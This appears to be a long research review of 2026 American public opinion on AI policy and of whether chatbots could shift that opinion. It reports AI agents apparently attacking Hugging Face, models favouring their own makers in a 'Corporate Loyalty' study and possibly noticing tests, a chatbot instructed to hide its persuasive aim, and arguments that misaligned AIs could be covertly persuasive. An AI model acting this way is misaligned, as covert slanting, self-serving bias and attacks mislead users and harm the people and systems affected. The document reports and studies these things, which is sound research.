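| New data centres in your area? | June–July | Oppose, 61% | 0% | 69% | 54% |
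| AI's effect on jobs over ten years? | June–July | Negative, 58% | 7% | 66% | 50% |
| AI's effect on the US over ten years? | June–July | Negative, 39% | 8% | 41% | 36% |
| AI's effect on household utility costs? | Feb–March | Negative, 38% | 26% | 45% | 31% |
| AI's effect on US competition with China? | Feb–March | Negative, 43% | 30% | 47% | 40% |
| Who should lead on regulating AI? | Feb–March | Federal government, 52% | 33% | 57% | 47% |

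Almost everyone could say whether the government had done enough, but a person can answer "too little" without knowing any existing rules. Using AI did not teach people much about how to govern it. Even among the heaviest users, 28 percent were unsure who should take the lead, compared with 42 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month.

Many people are also unsure about facts that matter to the policy debate. Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June whether the United States or China was more advanced in developing AI. Thirty-six percent said China, 12 percent said the United States, 18 percent said the two were about equal, and 33 percent were not sure. President Trump gives competition with China as his reason for not slowing AI down, so learning which country is ahead might change a voter's mind about his policy.

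### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

Americans seldom mention AI when Gallup (2026) asks them to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Gallup has no separate category for AI. The nearest, "advancement of computers/technology", never rose above 1 percent between January and July 2026 and was at 1 percent in each of the next two polls. Some people who fear that AI will take jobs may have answered "unemployment" instead, but only 1 to 3 percent gave that answer.

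Other subjects also came first for voters as the November midterm elections approached. Their top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran in the poll reported in Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). The economy and living costs were well ahead of AI in a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, described in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

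Yet the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. This is compatible with Gallup's result because Gallup counts only people who think of AI unprompted and rank it near the top, whereas the exit poll asked voters about the subject directly and let them call any number of issues major. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so it would have counted voters who were angry only about their electricity bills.

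Most people hear about AI and many say they care about it when asked, so it is not a low-salience question like the staffing of dialysis clinics. This makes people more likely to notice a message about it. But they know little about AI policies, so the message could still tell them something new.

### Whether voters have a party to follow

Republicans had been more worried about AI than Democrats since 2021, but in 2025 the two parties' supporters were equally worried. By September 2026, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to another AP-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, reported in October in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 63 percent of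 Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans called AI bad for society.

The polls asked different questions, so comparing them doesn't show that the parties were moving apart. Annenberg asked the same questions in the spring and the summer, and the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who wanted more regulation was 24 points in the first survey and 22 in the second.

The size of the partisan gap depends on the policy. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans would put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. But six in ten Democrats favoured coordinating AI policy with other countries, while six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone. Voters have heard the parties argue about international cooperation for decades, and may have applied the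 familiar positions to a new subject.

Voters asked about AI may also be judging whoever is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. The most likely reason is that a Republican had replaced a Democrat as president.

Neither party has a clear reputation on AI. When Fox News (2026) asked in April which party would handle it better, 51 percent chose the Democrats and 46 percent the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Most Republicans still picked their own party, so people will use a party label to answer a question about AI if a pollster offers one.

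Studies disagree about how much party matters. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the US Democrats and the German Greens were more likely than others to want limits on what AI systems produce, which matches what those parties' politicians say. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that in European data, support for legal rules depended largely on whether people thought existing rules were adequate. Both studies report correlations, so neither can show whether people learned their views from a party or chose a party that already shared them.

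### Before and after the hacks of summer 2026

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, earlier that month. If general opinion about AI were easy to change, news like this should have changed it.

Polls found little change in the share of people who think AI is moving too fast. In January, Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reported that 60 percent of registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. In February, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults put the figure at nearly two-thirds. The AP-NORC poll in September found 64 percent. Differences in the polls' wording and samples could hide a change of a few points, but probably not a large shift.

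The Bayesian model described earlier offers one explanation. Bad news about AI supported the view most people already leaned toward, so it gave them little reason to change their minds. It may have made them more certain, but these polls did not measure certainty.

The hacks may have affected narrower beliefs more. In the October poll for ABC and the Post, 73 percent of respondents, including majorities in both parties, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Sixty-five percent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. There is no earlier round of the same questions to show whether the hacking figure had risen.

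### Opinions that moved and opinions nobody has tested

Opinion about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, changed much faster than general worry about AI did. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of people opposed to new ones in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months. The 95 percent interval for the change runs from 7 to 17 points, and opposition rose by about as much among people who answered both surveys. The share expecting AI to harm the country showed no clear change, going from 42 to 39 percent, which is well within the margin of error.

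The second survey ended on 19 July, the day before OpenAI's finding, so the hacks are a poor explanation for the rise. Electricity bills are a more likely explanation. In the spring, a quarter of people had no view on how AI would affect utility costs, so news about bills could easily have given them new information.

Opposition to data centres rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, even though the Trump administration was encouraging companies to build them. This resembles the parallel movement that Coppock found in survey experiments, and is consistent with Tappin and colleagues' finding that people still respond to an argument when their leader takes the other side. But people were not randomly assigned to see the news, and Annenberg did not record what they had heard.

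Annenberg also measured how consistently individuals answered from one survey to the next. A correlation of 1 would mean that people stayed in exactly the same order, from the most favourable to the most hostile. The correlation was 0.55 for opinions of data centres and 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country. It was only 0.66 even when people reported their own behaviour, in this case how often they used AI. Views of AI's effect on the country were therefore about as stable as the method could be expected to show, although the calculation left out people who were unsure in either survey.

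Support for specific rules is broad but has faced little opposition. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to lead in technology, found majorities for government regulation of AI and for having independent experts test AI systems. A respondent gives up nothing by agreeing that someone should test AI. She might feel differently after hearing who would pay for an audit, what would happen to a company that failed one, or how much longer a useful medical product would take to arrive. Views on liability, meaning who pays when an AI system causes harm, might change in the same way.

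In a mid-September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few people wanted to stop AI development completely. Many wanted to slow it down, yet most also thought the country must develop AI faster than China. Those wishes conflict unless China slows down too. On Zaller's account of how people answer surveys, someone who holds both views could support or oppose a pause depending on which one came to mind first.

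The polls contain almost nothing on the moral status of AI systems, meaning whether their interests could matter for their own sake. None of Annenberg's thirteen questions about AI's impact is about this. An academic survey, Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience, has tracked related attitudes. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used answers from 1,099 Americans to study support for slowing AI or banning some advanced kinds, though those answers date from 2023.

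AI's moral status is probably the newest of these questions and the one with the fewest party cues, but opinions about it are not necessarily weak. Someone who has never thought about chatbot rights may still be certain, as soon as she hears the question, that a machine cannot suffer.

### How far the wording changes the answer

Two polls taken at almost the same time gave very different results. NBC News asked registered voters between 27 February and 3 March 2026 whether AI's benefits outweighed its costs. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 57 percent said the costs were greater and 34 percent said the benefits were. Annenberg's first survey, which began ten days earlier, let people say that the positive and negative effects would be equal. In that survey, 42 percent expected a negative effect, 17 percent expected a positive one, and 32 percent said the effects would be equal.

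NBC's negative figure is 15 points higher than Annenberg's, and its positive figure is 17 points higher. These gaps add up to 32 points, the same as the share who chose Annenberg's middle answer. The match is partly luck, since the questions and samples differed, but it suggests that people with mixed feelings split roughly evenly when a pollster makes them choose. A journalist could therefore report that there is a majority against AI or that there is no such majority, depending on the poll.

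Answers about who should regulate AI are even more sensitive to the choices offered. When Annenberg offered the federal government or the states, respondents preferred the federal government by 52 percent to 15. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a poll from December 2025, offered a longer list. The technology industry got 28 percent, state governments 26, Congress 24 and the president 11. Congress and the president together got 35 percent, 17 points less than the federal government got in Annenberg's survey.

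The same Fox poll asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully, to manage risks, and developing it rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. They chose careful development by 80 percent to 20, so mentioning China was not enough to produce a majority for rapid development. The wording may have widened that margin, though, because few people will say they oppose being careful.

Advocates can use this sensitivity. Demand Progress, a campaign group that favours regulation, paid for a poll of 2,257 likely voters on Republican efforts to stop states from passing AI laws. According to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025), 56 percent of Democrats wanted their leaders in Congress to block the policy. Yet when Annenberg asked who should take the lead, Democrats preferred the federal government to the states by 57 percent to 15.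 A person can consistently want both federal leadership and freedom for states to act. But Demand Progress asked about a policy associated with the other party, so the answers may reflect Democrats' views of Republicans as much as their views on AI.

These polls differ in more than their wording, so none of the comparisons is an experiment. A pollster could isolate the effect of wording by randomly giving each half of a 1,000-person sample a different version of the question. The margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points, small enough to confirm a 15-point effect.

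### Testing messages and proposals about AI

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) extends this approach with a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a proposal at random. Respondents compared pairs of proposed AI regulations, chose one from each pair and rated both on a seven-point scale. The proposals varied in their purpose (strengthening "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"), who drafted them (government authorities or technology firms) and whether they were national or international.

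Because every feature varies independently, researchers can compare the average rating of all the safety proposals with that of all the innovation proposals. The difference shows how much the purpose matters, whoever drafts the rules. In an ordinary poll on "AI regulation", people have to imagine these details. A conjoint experiment measures what people like in a proposal when they first see it, but not whether an argument would change their minds.

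*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) comes closer to testing persuasion. Participants answered questions about AI, read a packet of articles, and answered again. Four packets each described one of two kinds of AI system, either in human terms, as if it could think or want things, or in technical terms. A fifth, called "Doomsday", contained articles about severe, large-scale risks.

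The researchers included the Doomsday packet to check that one reading session could change views at all. If even those articles had no effect, finding no effect from human-sounding language would mean little. The packet also tests a risk message, with the usual limits of a survey experiment. General worry is hard to increase because many participants will already be worried. The same articles might have more effect on a question such as whether states should be allowed to regulate AI.

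### The 2026 campaigns

In 2026 both sides of the debate over AI rules spent heavily on American elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It wants a single set of light national rules for AI. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Its affiliate Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, maker of the Claude chatbot, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

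The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that the super PAC, Leading the Future, would run advertisements about subjects such as economic opportunity and immigration, even if that meant not mentioning AI. The cryptocurrency industry used the same strategy in 2024. Such advertisements could win votes without changing anyone's opinion of AI.

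The most expensive of these contests was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had sponsored New York's law on AI transparency and made AI safety central to his campaign. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Groups supporting him spent well over twice as much, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. The attacks focused on his past work for Palantir, a data-analysis company, and on the money behind him. With most votes counted, Micah Lasher led Bores by 39 percent to 35.

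The result does not show how much the advertising mattered. Lasher was the favourite from the start. The retiring congressman and the governor had endorsed him, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave at least $10 million to support his campaign. Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by making him better known, much as Bird and Peress found for long-shot presidential candidates. The two sides' advertisements may also have cancelled each other out, as Zaller thinks often happens between well-funded campaigns.

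The groups' win rates in November are no better a guide. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million over the year and that 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 won. But Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, and a group that backed only certain winners would have a perfect record even if its advertisements had no effect.

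Both networks spent most heavily in primaries. An analysis by The Intercept, reported in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), found that they put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections. Leading the Future thought that money did more to make a candidate's name known in primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Kalla and Broockman would also expect campaign contact to work best in primaries. The Intercept also attributes the pattern to the industry cutting back when it saw how unpopular AI and data centres had become.

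In Texas and Ohio, the Democrats Gina Hinojosa and Sherrod Brown campaigned on unease about data centres and beat Republican incumbents (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*). In South Carolina, the Republican senator Darline Graham lost despite more than $4 million in support from groups allied with the AI industry. But Democrats did well across the country that night, so all three results might have been the same if nobody had mentioned AI, and it would have taken a field experiment to find out.

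The campaigns may matter more for the positions they gave the parties. Miller and colleagues report that some Democrats in Congress see the results as a mandate to confront the technology companies, while Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". If other politicians in each party take the same positions, voters who have never heard of an AI audit will soon know where their party stands on AI.

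## Whether an AI system could sway opinion about AI

Nobody knows how many minds the 2026 campaigns over AI rules changed. A chatbot could discuss the same rules with voters one at a time. It might have an unusual amount of influence if five things are true:

1. People with weak opinions about AI move further than people with strong ones.
2. AI systems can talk to a great many of them.
3. These people don't discount the arguments because the system, or the company that made it, has an interest in the answer.
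4. Opposing messages arrive late or not at all.
5. The new opinions change votes, laws or other decisions.

The total effect depends on all five, so a chatbot that persuades people easily will have little effect if few people talk to it.

### Whether opinions about AI move easily

The most direct test would be to have a chatbot argue one side of a question about AI regulation, AI risk or the moral status of AI, then compare how much it changes people's opinions with how much it changes them on older political issues. No such experiment has turned up, though one may exist.

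*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) came closest to testing whether an AI system could sway opinion about AI. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six chatbots for about ten minutes. Three-quarters discussed a policy topic and the rest travel. About half of the policy proposals were about chatbots themselves, such as which sources they should cite and whether they may use people's past conversations without telling them. The others were about voting, energy, taxes and benefits. The chatbots acted as discussion partners and had no side to argue.

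On a scale from 0 to 10, people's answers changed by an average of 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals and 0.94 on the others. These averages count changes in either direction, so they include random error, and the difference between them doesn't show that opinions about AI are easier to move. Random errors with a standard deviation of 1.15 points in each answer on the chatbot proposals, and 0.83 on the others, would produce both averages even if nobody's opinion had changed. We would expect larger errors where opinions are weak, whether or not those opinions are easier to change.

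The conversations did have some effect, because on many proposals opinion moved in a consistent direction among people who discussed them but not among people who discussed travel. However, participants were no more likely to say the chatbot had changed their views on AI policy (43.8 percent) than on the other subjects (44.0 percent).

In March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs an institute that warns about advanced AI, tried to change opinions about AI risk in a talk at Harvard based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then answered a moderator's objections and the audience's questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the views of 89 people before and after the event. The 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something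 similarly severe by 12 points. Those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3 points, and the ten self-described experts lowered theirs by 4.

All the groups began with similar estimates, so the newcomers didn't simply have more room to move. Their confidence also rose the most, as the Bayesian model predicts. But there was no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. The fall among experts came from only two people. Attendees reported their prior knowledge only after the event, and someone who had just changed her mind might remember having known less.

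Many people already have reasons to lean either way. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77 percent of respondents said they felt enthusiastic about the benefits of chatbots and 70 percent said they felt worried about the risks, so at least 47 percent reported both. If Zaller is right about how people answer surveys, a chatbot could change such a person's answer just by reminding her of only one of these feelings, though the change might not last long.

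### Finding people who will talk

A campaign that builds a persuasive chatbot still has to get people to use it. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that AI makes political content cheaper to produce but does little to win it an audience. In their view, people therefore exaggerate the threat to elections. For *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues paid British adults to talk to a chatbot about a political cause. They suspect that getting anyone to engage outside a paid survey is a bigger problem than choosing the right persuasion technique.

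As with leaflets, people with weak opinions are probably the hardest to reach. But a chatbot can talk to everyone at once, which gives it a clear advantage over human campaigners. In the experiments for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), some participants never got to talk to a human persuader because none was free.

General-purpose assistants avoid the recruiting problem because about half of Americans already used chatbots by early 2026. Suppose a tenth of those users ask about AI rules in a given year, and the assistant's answers lean far enough one way to move their opinions by 3 points. Average opinion among all Americans would move by 0.5 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.15 points, too little for a poll to detect. But on an obscure rule, the people who asked might be most of the people who ever form a view.

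### The positions chatbots take by default

An assistant's answers could lean one way without anyone intending it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 language models how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. When AI researchers answered the same question in 2023, their median was 5 percent, and the middle 90 percent answered between 0 and 70 percent. Most models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

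A person who consults several chatbots could therefore conclude that experts agree on a figure of about 10 percent. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys of experts. The same answer would push most of Soares's audience toward a lower number than their own and many AI researchers toward a higher one. Someone with no number in mind might adopt the chatbot's.

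Kauk sent a single English prompt through a programming interface and required a number as the answer. Someone who asks an app whether AI is dangerous could get a vaguer answer, or one that depends on how she phrases the question.

The models favour AI on questions about careers and money. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models asked for advice on what to study or invest in usually put AI first when they mentioned it. They also predicted salaries about 10 percent higher when a job title was changed to one related to AI and every other detail stayed the same. A chatbot can therefore give a worrying estimate of extinction risk and still recommend a degree in AI. Neither result shows whether chatbots favour compulsory audits or stricter liability.

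A chatbot's answers about its own mind depend partly on how people set it up. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) describes asking models to rate how conscious they were from 0 to 10, and also inducing models to claim consciousness. A company could presumably make its chatbot claim or deny consciousness to millions of users. Few of them will have thought much about the question, although some will be certain of the answer anyway.

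### Whether people discount an interested party

Companies that make chatbots have a great deal to gain or lose from AI policy, and they don't all want the same policies. OpenAI's president and Anthropic gave money to opposing sides in the 2026 campaigns.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether chatbots favour their makers. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and had other models score how favourable each answer was. They then checked whether each company's models gave more favourable answers about their own company than about the others, and more favourable answers about it than the other companies' models gave. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (the most extreme favouritism possible), xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The models from Google, Meta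 and Alibaba showed no clear favouritism.

In one example, a DeepSeek model read a report that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, and answered that the accusation was no reason to regulate DeepSeek more. That answer could be reasonable, so Finke and Casper needed thousands of comparisons to find the pattern. A user who sees one such answer can't tell whether it is biased. The newest models from the four companies showed the least favouritism, although they may have been better at noticing that they were being tested. The study was about scandals at particular companies, so we can't infer from it how the models would discuss a rule that applied to the whole industry.

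Two experiments tested whether people trust a chatbot less once they know about its bias or its aims. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control works as its supporters claim. Before talking with ChatGPT, some participants read that it had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed. A stronger version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. ChatGPT then argued for the economists' view over three rounds of messages.

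Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but some participants saw no label and some saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. Others saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

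| Experiment | What participants learned beforehand | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and Robison (scale 0–4) | Nothing | 1.20 |
| | ChatGPT favours the other party, mild version | 0.93 |
| | ChatGPT favours the other party, strong version | 0.86 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (scale 0–100) | Nothing | 12.6 |
| | It is an AI | 13.1 |
| | It is an AI, with its aim and instructions | 6.3 |

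The strong warning about party bias reduced persuasion by 28 percent (95 percent interval 16 to 40). The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34 to 22 percent. People who saw the warning wrote more and argued back more, as the theory of motivated reasoning predicts. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no sign that the warning's effect depended on how much people said they knew about the topic.

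The AI label made no difference, probably because nearly everyone had already realised they were talking to a machine. Revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions cut its effect in half. Since August 2026 the European Union has required chatbot providers to tell people that they are talking to an AI, which is the kind of disclosure that made no difference here. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which an earlier chatbot had been especially persuasive, so the 12.6-point effect is not typical. Revealing the aim and instructions reduced the effect on both the more and the less persuadable half of those issues.

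A more general warning may help too. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants read a short warning before talking to a chatbot that tried to change their minds. In one of the studies, some also learned what their chatbot was trying to achieve.

Warnings made people in these experiments more resistant to persuasion, but much of the effect remained. None of the warnings was about a company's stake in AI policy. A voter who asks ChatGPT whether OpenAI should pay for harm caused by its products may notice the conflict of interest without a warning, as she would if a tobacco company offered her advice about smoking. She might then be harder to persuade on that question than on the staffing of dialysis clinics, even if she knows equally little about both.

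Disclosure would also do little about unintended bias. If an assistant describes its maker more favorably because of the text it was trained on, there may be no instruction to disclose.

### Whether the other side replies

People hear plenty from both sides about AI in general. Soares's readers also see advertisements for AI products, and both campaign networks can afford to answer each other. A chatbot that argued for or against slowing AI down would be one of many sources making such arguments.

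A narrow rule on audits or liability is different because few people discuss it. A user could ask the chatbot for the best argument on the other side, or ask another company's chatbot, but the second might give her much the same answer. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx found no reliable differences in how their six models changed opinion, and Kauk found that newer models agreed more closely with one another about extinction risk. Competition might produce chatbots that readily point out rival companies' scandals, but it is less likely to produce disagreement about a rule that would cost all the companies money.

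A late reply can still work, as it did in the conspiracy experiments and in Chong and Druckman's. Going first on AI policy would therefore give a lasting advantage mainly if the other side never replied, or if people kept consulting the same assistant.

### From opinions to decisions

A changed survey answer affects policy only if somebody acts on it. In two experiments with 14,779 people, Hackenburg and colleagues had chatbots try to persuade participants to sign one of eight real British petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with non-political conversations.

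These are large effects for a chat of about seven minutes. But the methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Chatbots that focused on facts about the issue were among the best at raising support for the petition and the worst at getting people to sign it, although they still raised signing by 16.2 points. A chatbot that could combine all the techniques, such as appealing to emotion and helping people plan when to act, raised signing by 23.7 points.

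The correlation between a conversation's effect on opinion and its effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight in the second. Neither is distinguishable from zero, but both are rough estimates because there were so few versions. By a standard calculation, the true correlation in the first experiment could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the second estimate is even less certain. The experiments give good reason not to assume that a chatbot that changes minds will also change behaviour by a similar amount, though they don't prove that opinion and action are unrelated.

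The two effects also occurred among different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already had. This weakens the argument about unformed opinions, because a chatbot might persuade someone who had never thought about AI audits that they were a good idea, but she might still take no action.

An AI system could have more effect by mobilising people who have already made up their minds. Most Americans already wanted more regulation of AI in 2026, so advocates of regulation would have many more supporters to mobilise than their opponents. If people respond to AI petitions as they did to the British ones, a chatbot could affect AI policy without changing anyone's opinion of AI. However, signing a petition takes little effort, so the results may not carry over to attending a planning meeting or changing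 a vote.

Some decisions about AI depend on very few people. A council of seven members might decide whether a data centre gets built, and a handful of legislators might write the rule on audits. No known experiment has tested whether a chatbot can persuade such people. The newspaper opinion articles described earlier changed views in a study that included congressional staff, so a good argument can still persuade people with professional experience of politics. But council members also hear from residents, lawyers and the company itself, so someone would probably answer a chatbot's arguments.

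Officials could also use a chatbot themselves to learn about a technical subject. How willing the public is to accept this depends partly on trust, since the strong warning about ChatGPT's party bias made people less willing to let politicians use AI to gather information on policy.

### Why sceptics and worriers disagree

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than we tend to think, because they judge a message by whether it fits what they already believe, whether the arguments are good, and whether the source is competent and well-meaning. He uses this "epistemic vigilance" to explain why most attempts at mass persuasion fail. His theory leaves more room for influence on unfamiliar questions, because someone with no opinion about AI audits has few beliefs to check a claim against. She would have to rely more on her judgement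 of the source, which the experiments on bias and disclosure changed.

The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* identifies this reliance on the source as the danger. It argues that a persuasive AI would be like an adviser, not the salesman people imagine. Users would have every reason to trust it because its advice was usually good, and would find it difficult to notice the few occasions when it was not. That would be hardest on questions they knew little about. An expert on AI liability might catch a slanted answer, but most people who asked about the subject would not be experts.

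In *Persuasion Tools*, written two years before ChatGPT appeared, Kokotajlo (2020) expected persuasive technology and people's defences against it to improve gradually together. He thought society would reason somewhat worse as a result, but not massively worse. His concern was with public debate as a whole, including people with firm beliefs, so it doesn't depend on weak opinions being easier to change. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that AI can change people's beliefs in experiments but that there is little evidence of large effects outside them.

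Sceptics and worriers could both be right, but about different situations. Mercier's examples are mostly propagandists, politicians and advertisers, whose audiences know that someone wants something from them. An assistant that has helped a person with her tax return and her child's homework for a year is more like a well-informed friend. The experiments so far have mostly tested conversations of a few minutes with a chatbot that participants didn't know and had no reason to trust. Researchers could test which comparison fits better by randomly assigning people assistants with different leanings on AI policy and measuring their opinions after months of ordinary use. However, they would need participants' informed consent, and asking for it would make people wary.
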